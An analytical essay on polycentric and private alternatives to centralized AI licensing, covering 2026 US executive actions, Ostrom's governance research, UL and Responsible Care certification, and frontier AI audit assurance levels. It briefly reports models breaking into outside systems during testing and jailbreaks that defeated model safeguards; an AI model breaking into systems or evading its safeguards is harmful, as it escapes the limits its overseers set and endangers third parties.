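# Polycentric and private alternatives to centralized AI licensing

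## What centralized licensing is, and what its critics would put in its place

Under centralized licensing of artificial intelligence, a company may not train or release an AI model without permission from a single government body. Proponents aim it at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They worry most about catastrophic risk, meaning unlikely events whose losses could exceed what the responsible company or the private insurance market can pay. Critics of licensing, many of them libertarians, mostly still want safety rules for AI, but they want several bodies to make and enforce them at once: standards organizations, private inspectors, industry associations, courts, insurers and competing states. Rules that rest on contract, membership, reputation or insurance instead of a public regulator are usually called private ordering. Polycentric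 governance is a broader term for rule by several formally independent centers that overlap, compete and adjust to one another under some shared rules. These centers can include courts and rival governments as well as private firms.

### The parts of a license

Licensing has four parts. First, a threshold determines which models need a license, for instance by the computing power used in training or by scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Second, the licensor or someone it trusts reviews the model. Third, the developer may not proceed until the licensor grants permission, so a delay stops the developer just as a refusal would. Fourth, the licensor can revoke the license, which gives it leverage over the developer once the model is on the market.

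A license differs from other kinds of oversight because it requires permission. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, a July 2026 bill, has a threshold and a review, but it would make inspection compulsory without requiring a license. As the law firm King & Spalding explains in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market, or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. They would not need the agency's approval, and they could ignore whatever its testers found.

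Licensing is an old way to regulate a trade. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, cites an English statute of 1552 that required licenses for alehouses. The statute shut everyone without a license out of the trade and made licensees answer for disorder among their customers. An AI license would likewise exclude some companies from the business and make the rest responsible for what their users do.

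### Control before release and sanctions after harm

Licensing acts before a model is released, while lawsuits and fines act after it has done damage. A licensor must predict what a model will do, and review burdens the developers of harmless models as well as those of dangerous ones. A court judges harm that has actually occurred, which means someone must suffer it before the court can act. In the meantime, each developer chooses its own precautions, knowing that a court may later rule against it.

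Some rule is necessary in either case because a model can harm third parties. A developer and its customer can settle by contract who bears the loss if the model fails the customer. But a hospital has no such contract when an attacker breaks into its network with the model's help, and the developer could not have bargained with it in advance because nobody knew which hospital would be attacked. Unless some rule makes the developer bear part of that loss, it will ignore the loss when deciding how much to spend on safeguards, and will spend too little. A libertarian can accept such a rule because the break-in violates the hospital's rights. The remaining dispute is over who should write the rule and whether it should apply before release or after harm.

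### From Altman's proposal to the summer of 2026

The best-known call for AI licensing came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in 2023 asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and that could revoke those licenses. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, soon made a similar proposal. Congress did not create the agency. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, and for a time federal licensing seemed very unlikely.

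The idea of licensing came back after April 2026, when the developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework for early government access to "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA decides which models fall into that category. Under the framework, developers would give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) bars officials from reading these provisions as authority for a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

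Ten days later the government used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for all customers, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The controls lasted until June 30. Citing a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, DW reported that the department lifted them after Anthropic agreed to conditions, including a commitment to proactive security work. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the interval ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

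While the controls were still in force, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. On June 26, OpenAI launched a preview for a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government, and said such a process should not become the long-term default. According to a second Axios report, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the restrictions included government approval of each customer and a limit of around 20 partners, which was more severe than OpenAI had expected.

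*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that no single step in this sequence creates a licensing regime, but that together the steps amount to one. They match the four parts of a license fairly well. The NSA's director sets the threshold in secret, and officials conduct a review. OpenAI waited for a green light, which Axios reported on July 8, and the export controls on Anthropic had the effect of a revocation.

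A developer that released a covered model without telling anyone would break no published federal licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), therefore describes the June order as stopping short of formal licensing, and warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. The Center answers that developers who saw what happened to Anthropic will not decline. This is an inference about motive, but it is plausible because the two cases were two weeks apart. In effect, the United States acquired much of a licensor's power without the law that normally goes with it. Developers have no published criteria to meet, and section 5 of the order gives them no rights they could enforce in court.

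Little of that has changed since September. The administration finalized the voluntary framework in August, but on September 10 CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that it was still unpublished. A month later, Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center's critique, reported in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or who has access to it. On September 29 the White House issued another executive order and announced an accord with industry. There the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). In October Trump gave the job of coordinating federal AI policy to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

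### The case against a single licensor

The critics' first complaint is that regulators do not know enough. The people who best understand a new model work for the company that built it, and a licensor has to judge the model before it is in wide use. The government's June 12 action looks like an example. Anthropic believed officials were responding to a method of getting around Fable's safeguards. Its staff reviewed the demonstration and concluded that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without such a method. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government's letter gave no specifics, so outsiders cannot tell who was right. Governments can also become better informed. The federal testing center has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, notes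 that the British institute found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across the board, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch.

Critics worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Wheeler draws on his experience at the FCC, which oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. Broadcast licenses once carried duties of fairness and diversity, but the industry got these weakened, and licensees used their protected position to gain political power. Early signs in AI point the same way. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, observes that the large companies have read the unpublished federal rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Wheeler would still regulate AI federally, through a new agency that enforces standards of behavior on every AI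 provider, licensed or not.

Another argument against a single licensor is that its mistakes bind every developer. When one of several certifiers errs, the others' clients can carry on, and disagreement among the certifiers may expose the error. Anthropic warned that the standard behind the June directive, if officials applied it across the industry, would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer. The argument holds for wrongful refusals, but for wrongful approvals it depends on how the reviewers' decisions are combined. Suppose that five reviewers each have a 10 percent chance of passing a dangerous model, and that their errors are independent. If the developer needs all five approvals, the model gets through once in 100,000 times, far less often than with a single licensor that has the same error rate. If any one approval is enough, it gets through about 41 percent of the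 time, far more often than with the single licensor.

The last objection is that a president who controls the release of models can favor friends and punish enemies. The Center for American Progress offers a hypothetical in which an administration, before an election, quietly names one party's national committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model and leaves out the other's. The traditional American safeguard was the independent commission, whose members a president could remove only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ended that protection in June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, after Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission without claiming any such cause. In Gadinis's reading, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, and a new AI regulator would too. He applies this point to Senator John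 Thune's proposal for an office with power to block a model's release. He also applies it to the Treasury's plan for an industry self-regulator modeled on FINRA, the brokers' own watchdog, because that body would report to a Treasury official, so the objection covers some of the private alternatives as well.

Reports about the federal testing center lend some support to this worry. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, whose offices had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. On November 8, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*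 (2026), cited two former officials who said the White House arrangement was informal. The center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and some people told the AP that closeness to the president might bring the center more prominence and money. Still, a tester that publishes nothing and reports to the officials who decide on restrictions cannot serve as a check on them.

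### The licensor's reply

A supporter of licensing can accept much of this and still argue that some harms can only be controlled in advance, so somebody must have the power to refuse permission. Sanctions after a harm deter a company only up to what it has to lose, and compensate victims only up to what it can pay. A company worth $100 billion can lose no more from a disaster that costs $10 trillion than from one that costs $100 billion, and no court can compensate the dead. Nor can a developer recall a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, once it has published them and others have copied them.

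The sharpest complaints about the June 2026 directive came from people who accept this. Anthropic disputed the directive but said in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. It counts the recently introduced Frontier Act among the early attempts at legislation. Those limits would still have force after *Slaughter*, because a judge can overrule an official even if the president can fire that official at will.

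But this reply shows only that someone must act beforehand, and that need not be a licensor. An insurer can refuse cover, or a certifier can withhold a mark that every large customer demands, although a developer with enough money can go ahead without either. Licensing can also come too late. A license required only for release does not prevent harm during testing, and in several incidents that companies disclosed in 2026, models broke into outside systems at that stage. Wheeler also raises the problem of "pirate" AI, in which people run and modify freely available models without asking anyone, much as unlicensed broadcasters set up transmitters in attics.

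The main mechanisms compare as follows in their usual forms.

| Mechanism | Who sets the rule | Who checks | Who pays | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government licensing | Legislature and agency | Agency | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Refusal or loss of permission; fines |
| Voluntary standards and certification | Private standards organization | Certifier | Developer | Loss of the certificate and of customers who require it |
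| Independent verification organizations (private inspectors that government approves) | Government sets goals; verifier sets tests | Verifier | Developer | Loss of certification and of any legal protection tied to it |
| Self-regulatory organization | Industry body, often under a public supervisor | The body's own examiners | Member companies | Fines, suspension, expulsion |
| Liability | Courts and legislatures | Judge or jury, after harm | Defendant, if it loses and can pay | Damages |
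| Insurance | Insurer, through the policy's terms | Insurer or its auditors | Developer, through premiums | Higher premiums; refusal of cover |
| Competing jurisdictions | Each state or country | Its own officials | Local taxpayers and companies | Local penalties; exclusion from the market |

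## How polycentric governance is supposed to work

The idea that several independent authorities can govern better than one grew out of a dispute about American cities. In the 1950s, reformers complained that metropolitan areas typically had too many governments, an "organized chaos" of overlapping towns, counties and special districts, and they wanted to merge them. Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called such areas polycentric and answered that their governments could work as a system if they competed, made contracts and had some way of settling disputes. They held that only observation could show whether the governments in a given area worked this way.

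Their main example was Lakewood, which became a city in 1954 and bought its municipal services from Los Angeles County. The county sold policing in units of one patrol car on continuous duty, with its support staff, at a set price. A city could instead hire a neighboring city or a private contractor for some services, or do the work itself. This arrangement separates provision (deciding what service residents will get, and paying for it) from production (doing the work). Some proposals for AI divide the job in much the same way, with government setting safety goals and private inspectors competing to check compliance.

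Ostrom and colleagues thought competition suited only services whose effects stay within the boundaries of the unit that pays for them. Pasadena had severe smog but covered too little of the region to control it. A city that made its factories clean up would also have put them at a disadvantage to competitors in neighboring cities, so each city could excuse its inaction by pointing to the others. Smog control went to county districts and increasingly to the state.

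Eleven years later, in *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) conceded that the earlier article had seriously neglected the general rules within which independent units adjust to one another. He also restated the conditions for a polycentric system to be efficient: its units must match the scale of the effects they deal with, they must cooperate where joint action benefits them, and another body must be available to resolve their conflicts. Laws never enforce themselves, he wrote, so some officials must be able to impose sanctions, but no single office can have a final monopoly of force.

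### The police studies

Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife and colleague at Indiana University, tested the case for merging police departments. National commissions wanted to abolish the smallest departments, which they assumed were wasteful and amateurish. In Indianapolis, she and her colleagues compared three independent towns, each with 18 to 25 officers, with three adjoining neighborhoods patrolled by the city's force of more than 1,100. All six areas were white, middle-class districts of single-family houses. *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) reports that the city force did no better on any measure. Residents it served were victims of crime more often, got help less often and waited longer for it. But the city spent about $10.72 per resident in those neighborhoods, compared with $12.76 in the towns, so the study could not show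 which was more efficient.

A comparison in the Chicago area was more lopsided. Phoenix and East Chicago Heights were poor Black villages that relied heavily on part-time officers. Elinor Ostrom's *On Righteousness, Evidence, and Reform* reports that Chicago spent 14 times as much per resident on policing similar neighborhoods, yet the villages' police performed at least as well. A department could also be too small. Among 44 neighborhoods around St. Louis, residents gave above-average ratings for rapid response in 79 percent of those with medium-sized departments (11 to 76 officers), 33 percent of those with smaller ones and 9 percent of those with the largest.

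These studies relied on surveys in matched neighborhoods and mostly concerned everyday patrol work. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom 2010), her Nobel lecture, describes a further study of 80 metropolitan areas, in which two police departments rarely provided the same service to the same citizens. Efficiency was higher where many departments worked directly with the public and a few producers supplied radio communications and crime laboratories. The evidence therefore supports small local monopolies that share some central facilities, but it has little bearing on the rival inspectors competing for the same client that many critics of AI licensing propose.

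Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili (2016), in *Re-evaluating community policing in a polycentric system*, acknowledge research suggesting that community policing, which the Ostrom studies had supported, was generally ineffective once cities adopted it widely. They attribute this to strategic interaction among federal, state and local law enforcement. If they are right, higher levels of government can distort a local center even when it is formally independent.

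### Eight principles from fisheries and canals

Elinor Ostrom's best-known work is on common-pool resources such as fisheries, forests and groundwater. It is hard to keep people from using these resources, and whatever one user takes is unavailable to others. The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that the users of an open pasture would inevitably ruin it. Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies and coded 44 groups of fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Of the 25 farmer-managed irrigation systems, 18 performed well, a higher share than among the government-managed ones. But 11 of the fishing groups had no organization.

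She first looked for particular rules that went with success and could not find any, since the rules varied too much from place to place. She then looked for broader regularities, and in *Governing the Commons* (1990) set out eight design principles that long-lived institutions shared and failed ones lacked. In the revised form that she gave in the lecture, they amount to this:

1. Clear boundaries separate legitimate users from everyone else, and the resource from its surroundings.
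2. The rules fit local conditions, and users bear costs in proportion to their benefits.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Those who monitor the users and the resource are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Sanctions start very low and rise for repeat offenders.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government recognizes the users' right to make their own rules.
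8. If the resource is part of a larger system, governance has several nested layers.

A later review of more than 100 studies found that about two-thirds confirmed the principles. This is good evidence that people can govern a shared resource without a central manager, but only under conditions that often don't hold. Where people did not know one another and could not communicate, they overused the resource, much as Hardin would have predicted.

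The principles describe institutions that survived and are less informative about how a polycentric system changes over time. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin et al., 2023) identifies long-term change as a gap in the research and proposes to study it by tracing how a system's context shapes its operations, how those operations produce outcomes, and how the outcomes lead people to adjust the system. On this account, durability depends on whether people who see a bad result can reach someone able to change the rule. The seventh and eighth principles add that communities rarely manage this alone. They need a government that lets them make their own rules and a larger unit to handle problems that cross their borders.

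### Four claimed advantages

Advocates' first claim is that polycentric governance speeds up learning, because different centers can try different policies at the same time. Elinor Ostrom made this central to her case on global warming in *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change* (Ostrom 2009), written for the World Bank. She argued that a single global policy would not earn enough trust from citizens and firms, and that each country would be tempted to let the others do the work. Smaller units could start without a treaty, compare results and copy what reduced emissions. But copying requires measurement, and while a city can estimate its emissions, nobody can count the AI disasters that a safety rule has prevented. Outsiders could not even compare procedures in September 2026, because the federal testing framework was still unpublished.

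The second advantage is local knowledge. Whitaker and colleagues hypothesized that small police forces did better because their officers met residents more often and passed information through fewer layers of command, but they had not yet tested this. Hospitals and banks know more than AI developers do about what could go wrong in their own work. This is a reason to prefer several specialized bodies to one general body, as the Cato Institute does.

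Policing in Nashville illustrates redundancy. The metropolitan force took its patrols off the street for roll call three times a day. Researchers who rode with the police of Berry Hill, a small independent community, found that these officers routinely patrolled the neighborhood next door, which was the metropolitan force's responsibility, and sometimes answered calls there. No one had planned this backup, which worked because the two forces did not hold roll call in the same way at the same time. AI inspectors who all ran the same tests would not provide similar protection, because a model that wrongly passed one inspection would also pass the others.

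The last advantage is exit. Residents can move to a better-run town, and a town can change contractors, which gives both some power over a poor performer. But exit improves quality only if the party that can leave also suffers from bad service. A developer that switches from a strict inspector to a lenient one may benefit while the public bears the extra risk. Competition among states and countries creates the same problem.

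### Order without the state

Polycentric governance in the Ostroms' sense includes courts, legislatures and police. Some libertarian economists go further and claim that private clubs and reputation can do most of what people expect government to do. Edward Stringham's *Private Governance* (2015) uses the early London stock market as an example. In 1734 Parliament banned many of the forward contracts that brokers traded, so courts would not enforce them. Brokers kept making these contracts in coffeehouses and mostly honored them, because a man who defaulted became known as a "lame duck" and found few people willing to trade with him. The brokers later acquired their own building, restricted entry to members and wrote a rulebook.

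This was a strong form of private ordering, and it worked because brokers met almost daily and could easily see who had not paid. The exchange had less power over outsiders. In 1814 conspirators spread a false report of Napoleon's death and sold government securities when prices rose. A committee of the exchange investigated, but it could not expel people who had never been members, and only a criminal court could punish them.

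A second limit is that a group can govern itself well and still harm outsiders. Peter Leeson showed in *The Invisible Hook* (2009) that pirate crews elected their captains, wrote down how they would divide the loot and compensated injured men, without a state to enforce these rules. Governing themselves well also made them better at robbing merchant ships. Frontier developers could likewise keep every promise they made to one another and still impose unacceptable risks on everyone else.

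### The principles applied to frontier AI

The boundary around users is fairly clear at the training stage, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but it disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights. The boundary around the resource is harder to draw. Ostrom classifies peace and security as public goods, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Freedom from an AI catastrophe is more like these goods than like a stock of fish, so principles drawn from fisheries apply to it only by analogy.

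Monitoring AI developers is much harder than monitoring a canal, where a farmer waiting for water has every reason to notice when a neighbor opens a gate out of turn. A developer cannot see into a rival's training run, and customers cannot tell from ordinary use whether a model would help someone build a weapon. A contract or law can give inspectors access, but outsiders must then trust the inspectors. If the "users" the monitors answer to are the developers, the arrangement formally satisfies the fourth principle but leaves the public unprotected.

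The greatest mismatch is in who bears the harm. Fishers who overfish have less to catch next year, so their rules protect their own livelihood. But when an attacker uses a model to disable a hospital, the hospital had no part in the developer's decisions. Applied literally, the third principle would give such victims a vote. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, comes close to this. It proposes giving ordinary people part of the decision-making power over AI, with citizen assemblies and participatory budgeting as models. It also concedes that AI is perhaps the opposite of a local issue. Such assemblies could express which risks people will accept, but someone with technical access would still need to find out what the risks are.

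Vincent Ostrom's requirement that units match the scale of effects points toward a larger authority. If a catastrophe would cross every border, no company, industry club or state covers everyone it would affect. A larger authority could decide how much safety it wants and let several bodies check for it, as in Lakewood, so the requirement does not by itself call for a licensor. But under the Ostroms' theory, developers and the inspectors they hire should not decide how much risk everyone else must bear.

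Finally, reputation and graduated sanctions work on people who expect to deal with one another again. Suppose a developer gains 10 by breaking a safety rule today, but then loses 2 in every later year because the rest of the industry shuns it. If it values each year at 90 percent of the year before, those future losses total 18, and it does better to comply. If it expects a 50 percent chance each year that the race will end, and that the shunning will end too, the losses total only about 2, and it does better to cheat. Frontier developers deal with one another repeatedly over customers, suppliers and staff, so the London brokers' method could have some effect on them. That effect weakens as companies come to believe that one of them may soon take a decisive lead.

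Most of the working examples scholars have found in AI are outside the frontier companies. In *Governing the Ungovernable*, Lozano Paredes (2025) applied Elinor Ostrom's principles to three organizations. Prime Intellect, which trains models on contributors' computers around the world, writes its rules into software and lets holders of its tokens vote. EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers on a chat server, with no constitution or formal membership, and relied on doing its research in the open so that anyone could spot errors. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, combines company policy with moderation by its users. Lozano Paredes concluded that such arrangements can complement or even replace state regulation, but also wrote that the three were not solving the governance problem.

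The more cautious of those judgments fits the evidence better. The cases show that scattered people can build and share AI models under their own rules, but not that such a community can stop a member from releasing something dangerous. Token voting also gives the most weight to those with the largest financial stake.

### When one error may be irreversible

Trial and error works only if people survive their errors and can correct them. A town that organizes its police badly can copy its neighbor the next year. But if one country permits a model that helps someone start a pandemic, stricter rules elsewhere will not keep the disease out, and each additional center is one more place where the fatal mistake could happen. A city's failed climate program does less harm, because emissions do their damage cumulatively and one city adds only slightly to the total. Ostrom's argument for many experiments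 therefore applies better to AI-assisted fraud, where losses also build up gradually, than to a single disaster.

Small failures can still be warnings of large ones. Developers learned something about their safeguards from the 2026 incidents in which models broke into outside systems during testing, and the harm was bearable. Other developers could learn from the incidents too because the companies disclosed them. Such lessons help only to the extent that a large failure resembles the small ones.

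Defenders of polycentricity reply that a monopoly regulator can make irreversible mistakes too. It might approve a dangerous model that a second reviewer would have stopped, or hold back a model that could have found a critical software flaw before attackers did. They are right that having only one licensor does not by itself make licensing safe, but this does not establish that several centers would make fewer fatal mistakes. That depends, as with the five reviewers discussed earlier, on whether a developer needs every approval or only one.

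A polycentric system could give any reviewer a veto over steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, and let each center decide everything else for itself and learn from the results. But if each of five independent reviewers wrongly refused 10 percent of safe models, together they would block about 41 percent of them. Developers would have good reason to look for a jurisdiction without the veto, and a single country that accepted them could make the veto ineffective for all the others.

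## Voluntary standards and certification

Voluntary certification is the simplest alternative to centralized licensing, and it needs no new law. A private body writes a standard, usually through a committee of manufacturers, engineers, insurers and large customers. A company that wants to show it meets the standard hires an auditor to inspect its products or procedures. If the company passes, the certifier (often the auditor's own firm) issues a certificate or lets the company put a mark on its product. The effect of certification then depends on whether other people care about the mark. Customers may refuse to buy without it, lenders may charge its holder less interest, a stock exchange may make it a condition of listing, and insurers may lower their premiums.

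A company that declines certification loses only the benefits the mark would have brought. How much care certification can encourage therefore depends on how valuable those benefits are. It also depends on the auditor, whom the company usually pays, and on the type of standard. A product standard sets a measurable result, such as how long a fire door must hold back flames. A management-system standard tells a company how to organize itself, for instance by assigning responsibility for risks and keeping records. An auditor can confirm that a company follows every such procedure and still learn little about how dangerous its products are.

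### When a mark separates safe firms from unsafe ones

Economists treat a certification mark as a signal, which informs customers only if safe firms can get the mark more cheaply than unsafe ones. Suppose customers would pay 100 for an AI model they knew to be safe and 60 for one they knew to be unsafe. If half the developers are safe but customers cannot tell which, every model sells for 80.

Now a certifier offers a mark. A safe developer already has the safeguards and only needs to document them, so it spends 10 to get the mark and keeps 100 − 10 = 90. An unsafe developer would have to spend 50 to build the safeguards or fake them convincingly. It would keep 100 − 50 = 50, which is less than the 60 it can earn without the mark, so it does not seek certification, and customers can rely on the mark.

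If the certifier asks only for paperwork that costs any developer 10, unsafe developers apply too. Customers eventually notice that half the certified models are unsafe and go back to paying 80, which leaves each developer with 70, or 10 less than before certification. No developer gains by dropping the mark, because customers would assume an unmarked model was unsafe and pay only 60. Every developer therefore keeps paying for a mark that doesn't help customers identify safe models.

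A higher fee does not solve this. A fee of 50 would exceed the price premium of 40, so safe developers would not want the mark either. Certification must cost unsafe developers more than safe ones, and a real test does this by failing unsafe applicants. With a fee of 10 and the same premium, an unsafe developer with a chance *p* of passing expects to gain 40*p* − 10. It expects to lose money by applying only if *p* is below one in four, so the test has to fail more than three-quarters of unsafe models.

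### Underwriters Laboratories

The best-known success is the UL mark on electrical goods. William Henry Merrill, an engineer who had inspected wiring for Boston's fire insurers, inspected the electrical installations at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. According to UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*, he then opened a laboratory in the city with $350 of equipment and signed his first test report in March 1894. A company history, *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, records 75 tests in the first year and about 1,000 in the first five. Merrill published a list of approved devices in 1898. In 1901 the laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, Inc., named after its new sponsor, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of fire insurers. Fees from manufacturers later replaced the insurers' money.

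Insurers wanted the laboratory because they paid when bad wiring burned down a building. No single insurer could afford to test every switch and socket, and its competitors would have benefited from the results for free. A joint laboratory spread the cost. As a group, the insurers also covered many of the neighboring buildings, so when a fire spread, they paid for the losses of people who had never bought the faulty device. This gave insurers a reason, which the device's buyer lacked, to care about harm to strangers.

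The label came after a 1903 fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre. According to UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*, Merrill was apparently struck by how easily companies could sell fire equipment that did not work. In 1906 he began labeling products meant to save lives, and by 1923 more than six million fire extinguishers carried the label.

The law helped make UL's mark a condition of sale. Cities adopted electrical codes that required approved equipment, and their inspectors accepted the label as proof, so a builder who installed unlabeled wiring risked failing inspection. Today the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration approves laboratories, including UL, to carry out safety tests. UL's history is therefore good evidence that private bodies can write standards and test products against them well, but weaker evidence that purely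 voluntary certification works. Merrill also had an easier technical problem than an AI auditor has. He could burn a door in a laboratory and see how long it lasted, and frequent real fires showed him which tests were too lenient.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried something closer to pure self-regulation. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14 percent of Americans had a favorable opinion of the industry. Its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the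 codes, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used mandatory emissions reports to the Environmental Protection Agency from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, for 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity. They estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure.

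Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to others in their branch. The gap was small, about a tenth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, a method that relies entirely on the few companies that joined or left. They therefore advised caution about concluding that the program did harm, but were more confident that it had not helped. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and non-members accounted for almost all of the faster reduction after 1990.

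One possible flaw is that members reported their emissions more honestly and so looked dirtier. Another is that companies choose whether to join, and those that do may differ in ways the data do not show. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this second problem in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant itself, such as regulatory pressure on another plant of the same company. They too found no reduction in pollution, and in several versions of the analysis membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 percent.

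King and Lenox explained the failure by contrasting chemical companies with fishers, whose rules protect the fish stock they depend on. The chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, which a trade association can improve by influencing public opinion instead of reducing pollution. Membership could even hide a company's carelessness, because it made careful and careless companies look alike, as the uninformative mark did in the example above.

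They thought that informed outsiders with the power to impose sanctions might fix the problem. The association later took a step in that direction by requiring every member, from 2005, to pass an audit by an independent certifier. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities either.

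These two results matter for AI because many proposals rely on independent auditors to make voluntary standards work. A likely explanation is that the auditors were checking management practices, which a company can follow without polluting less. Auditors also had less to add because the law had come to require most of what the program covered. Quality Digest reports that only a quarter of the program went beyond legal requirements by 2002, down from 87 percent in the late 1980s. The association, now the American Chemistry Council, reports better results in *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers*, including a 39 percent fall in sulfur-oxide emissions intensity. But without a comparison with non-members, such figures cannot show that the program caused the improvement.

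### Standards and audits for AI

The main international standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is more like the Responsible Care codes than a fire-door test. It requires a company to run an AI management system, which means setting policies, assessing the risks and effects of its AI systems, assigning responsibilities, and continually correcting problems. Independent certifiers audit companies against it. A certificate can assure customers that a company has a process for handling risk, but the standard does not set a level of danger at which the company must hold back a model.

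AIUC-1 is more closely tied to how a product behaves. It covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a customer's behalf, and combines a review of the company's controls with technical tests of the agent. Its requirements cover areas including leaks of customer data, security, harmful output and reliability, and most address risks to the business that deploys the agent. The AI Underwriting Company, which developed the standard, also sells insurance, so like Merrill's sponsors it could lose money if its standard is too weak.

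Neither standard was designed mainly for the developers of the most capable models. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of those developers but does not plan to conduct them itself. According to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, AVERI had raised $7.5 million, partly from the AI Underwriting Company and from current and former employees of frontier developers.

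*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the institute's proposal, calls for auditors to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, because a model can do harm before release or after someone steals it. Auditors would need access to the model's internals, the training process, records of computing use, governance documents and staff. To protect secrets, the company could show its most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises.

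How much access an auditor needs depends on which of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) the audit is meant to reach. At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, outsiders test a particular system with limited access and rely heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the whole organization. At the two higher levels they take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out significant deception by the company. Kahn describes AAL-4 as "treaty grade", strong enough to support international agreements. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies, but consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

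In terms of the signaling example, an AAL-1 audit costs a careless developer more than a careful one, since the careless developer may have to fix what the testers find. It adds much less to the costs of a developer willing to mislead its auditor. Only AAL-4 would reliably exclude such a developer, and nobody can yet perform an audit at that level. Auditors are also scarce, because people qualified to do the work can often earn more at the companies they would examine.

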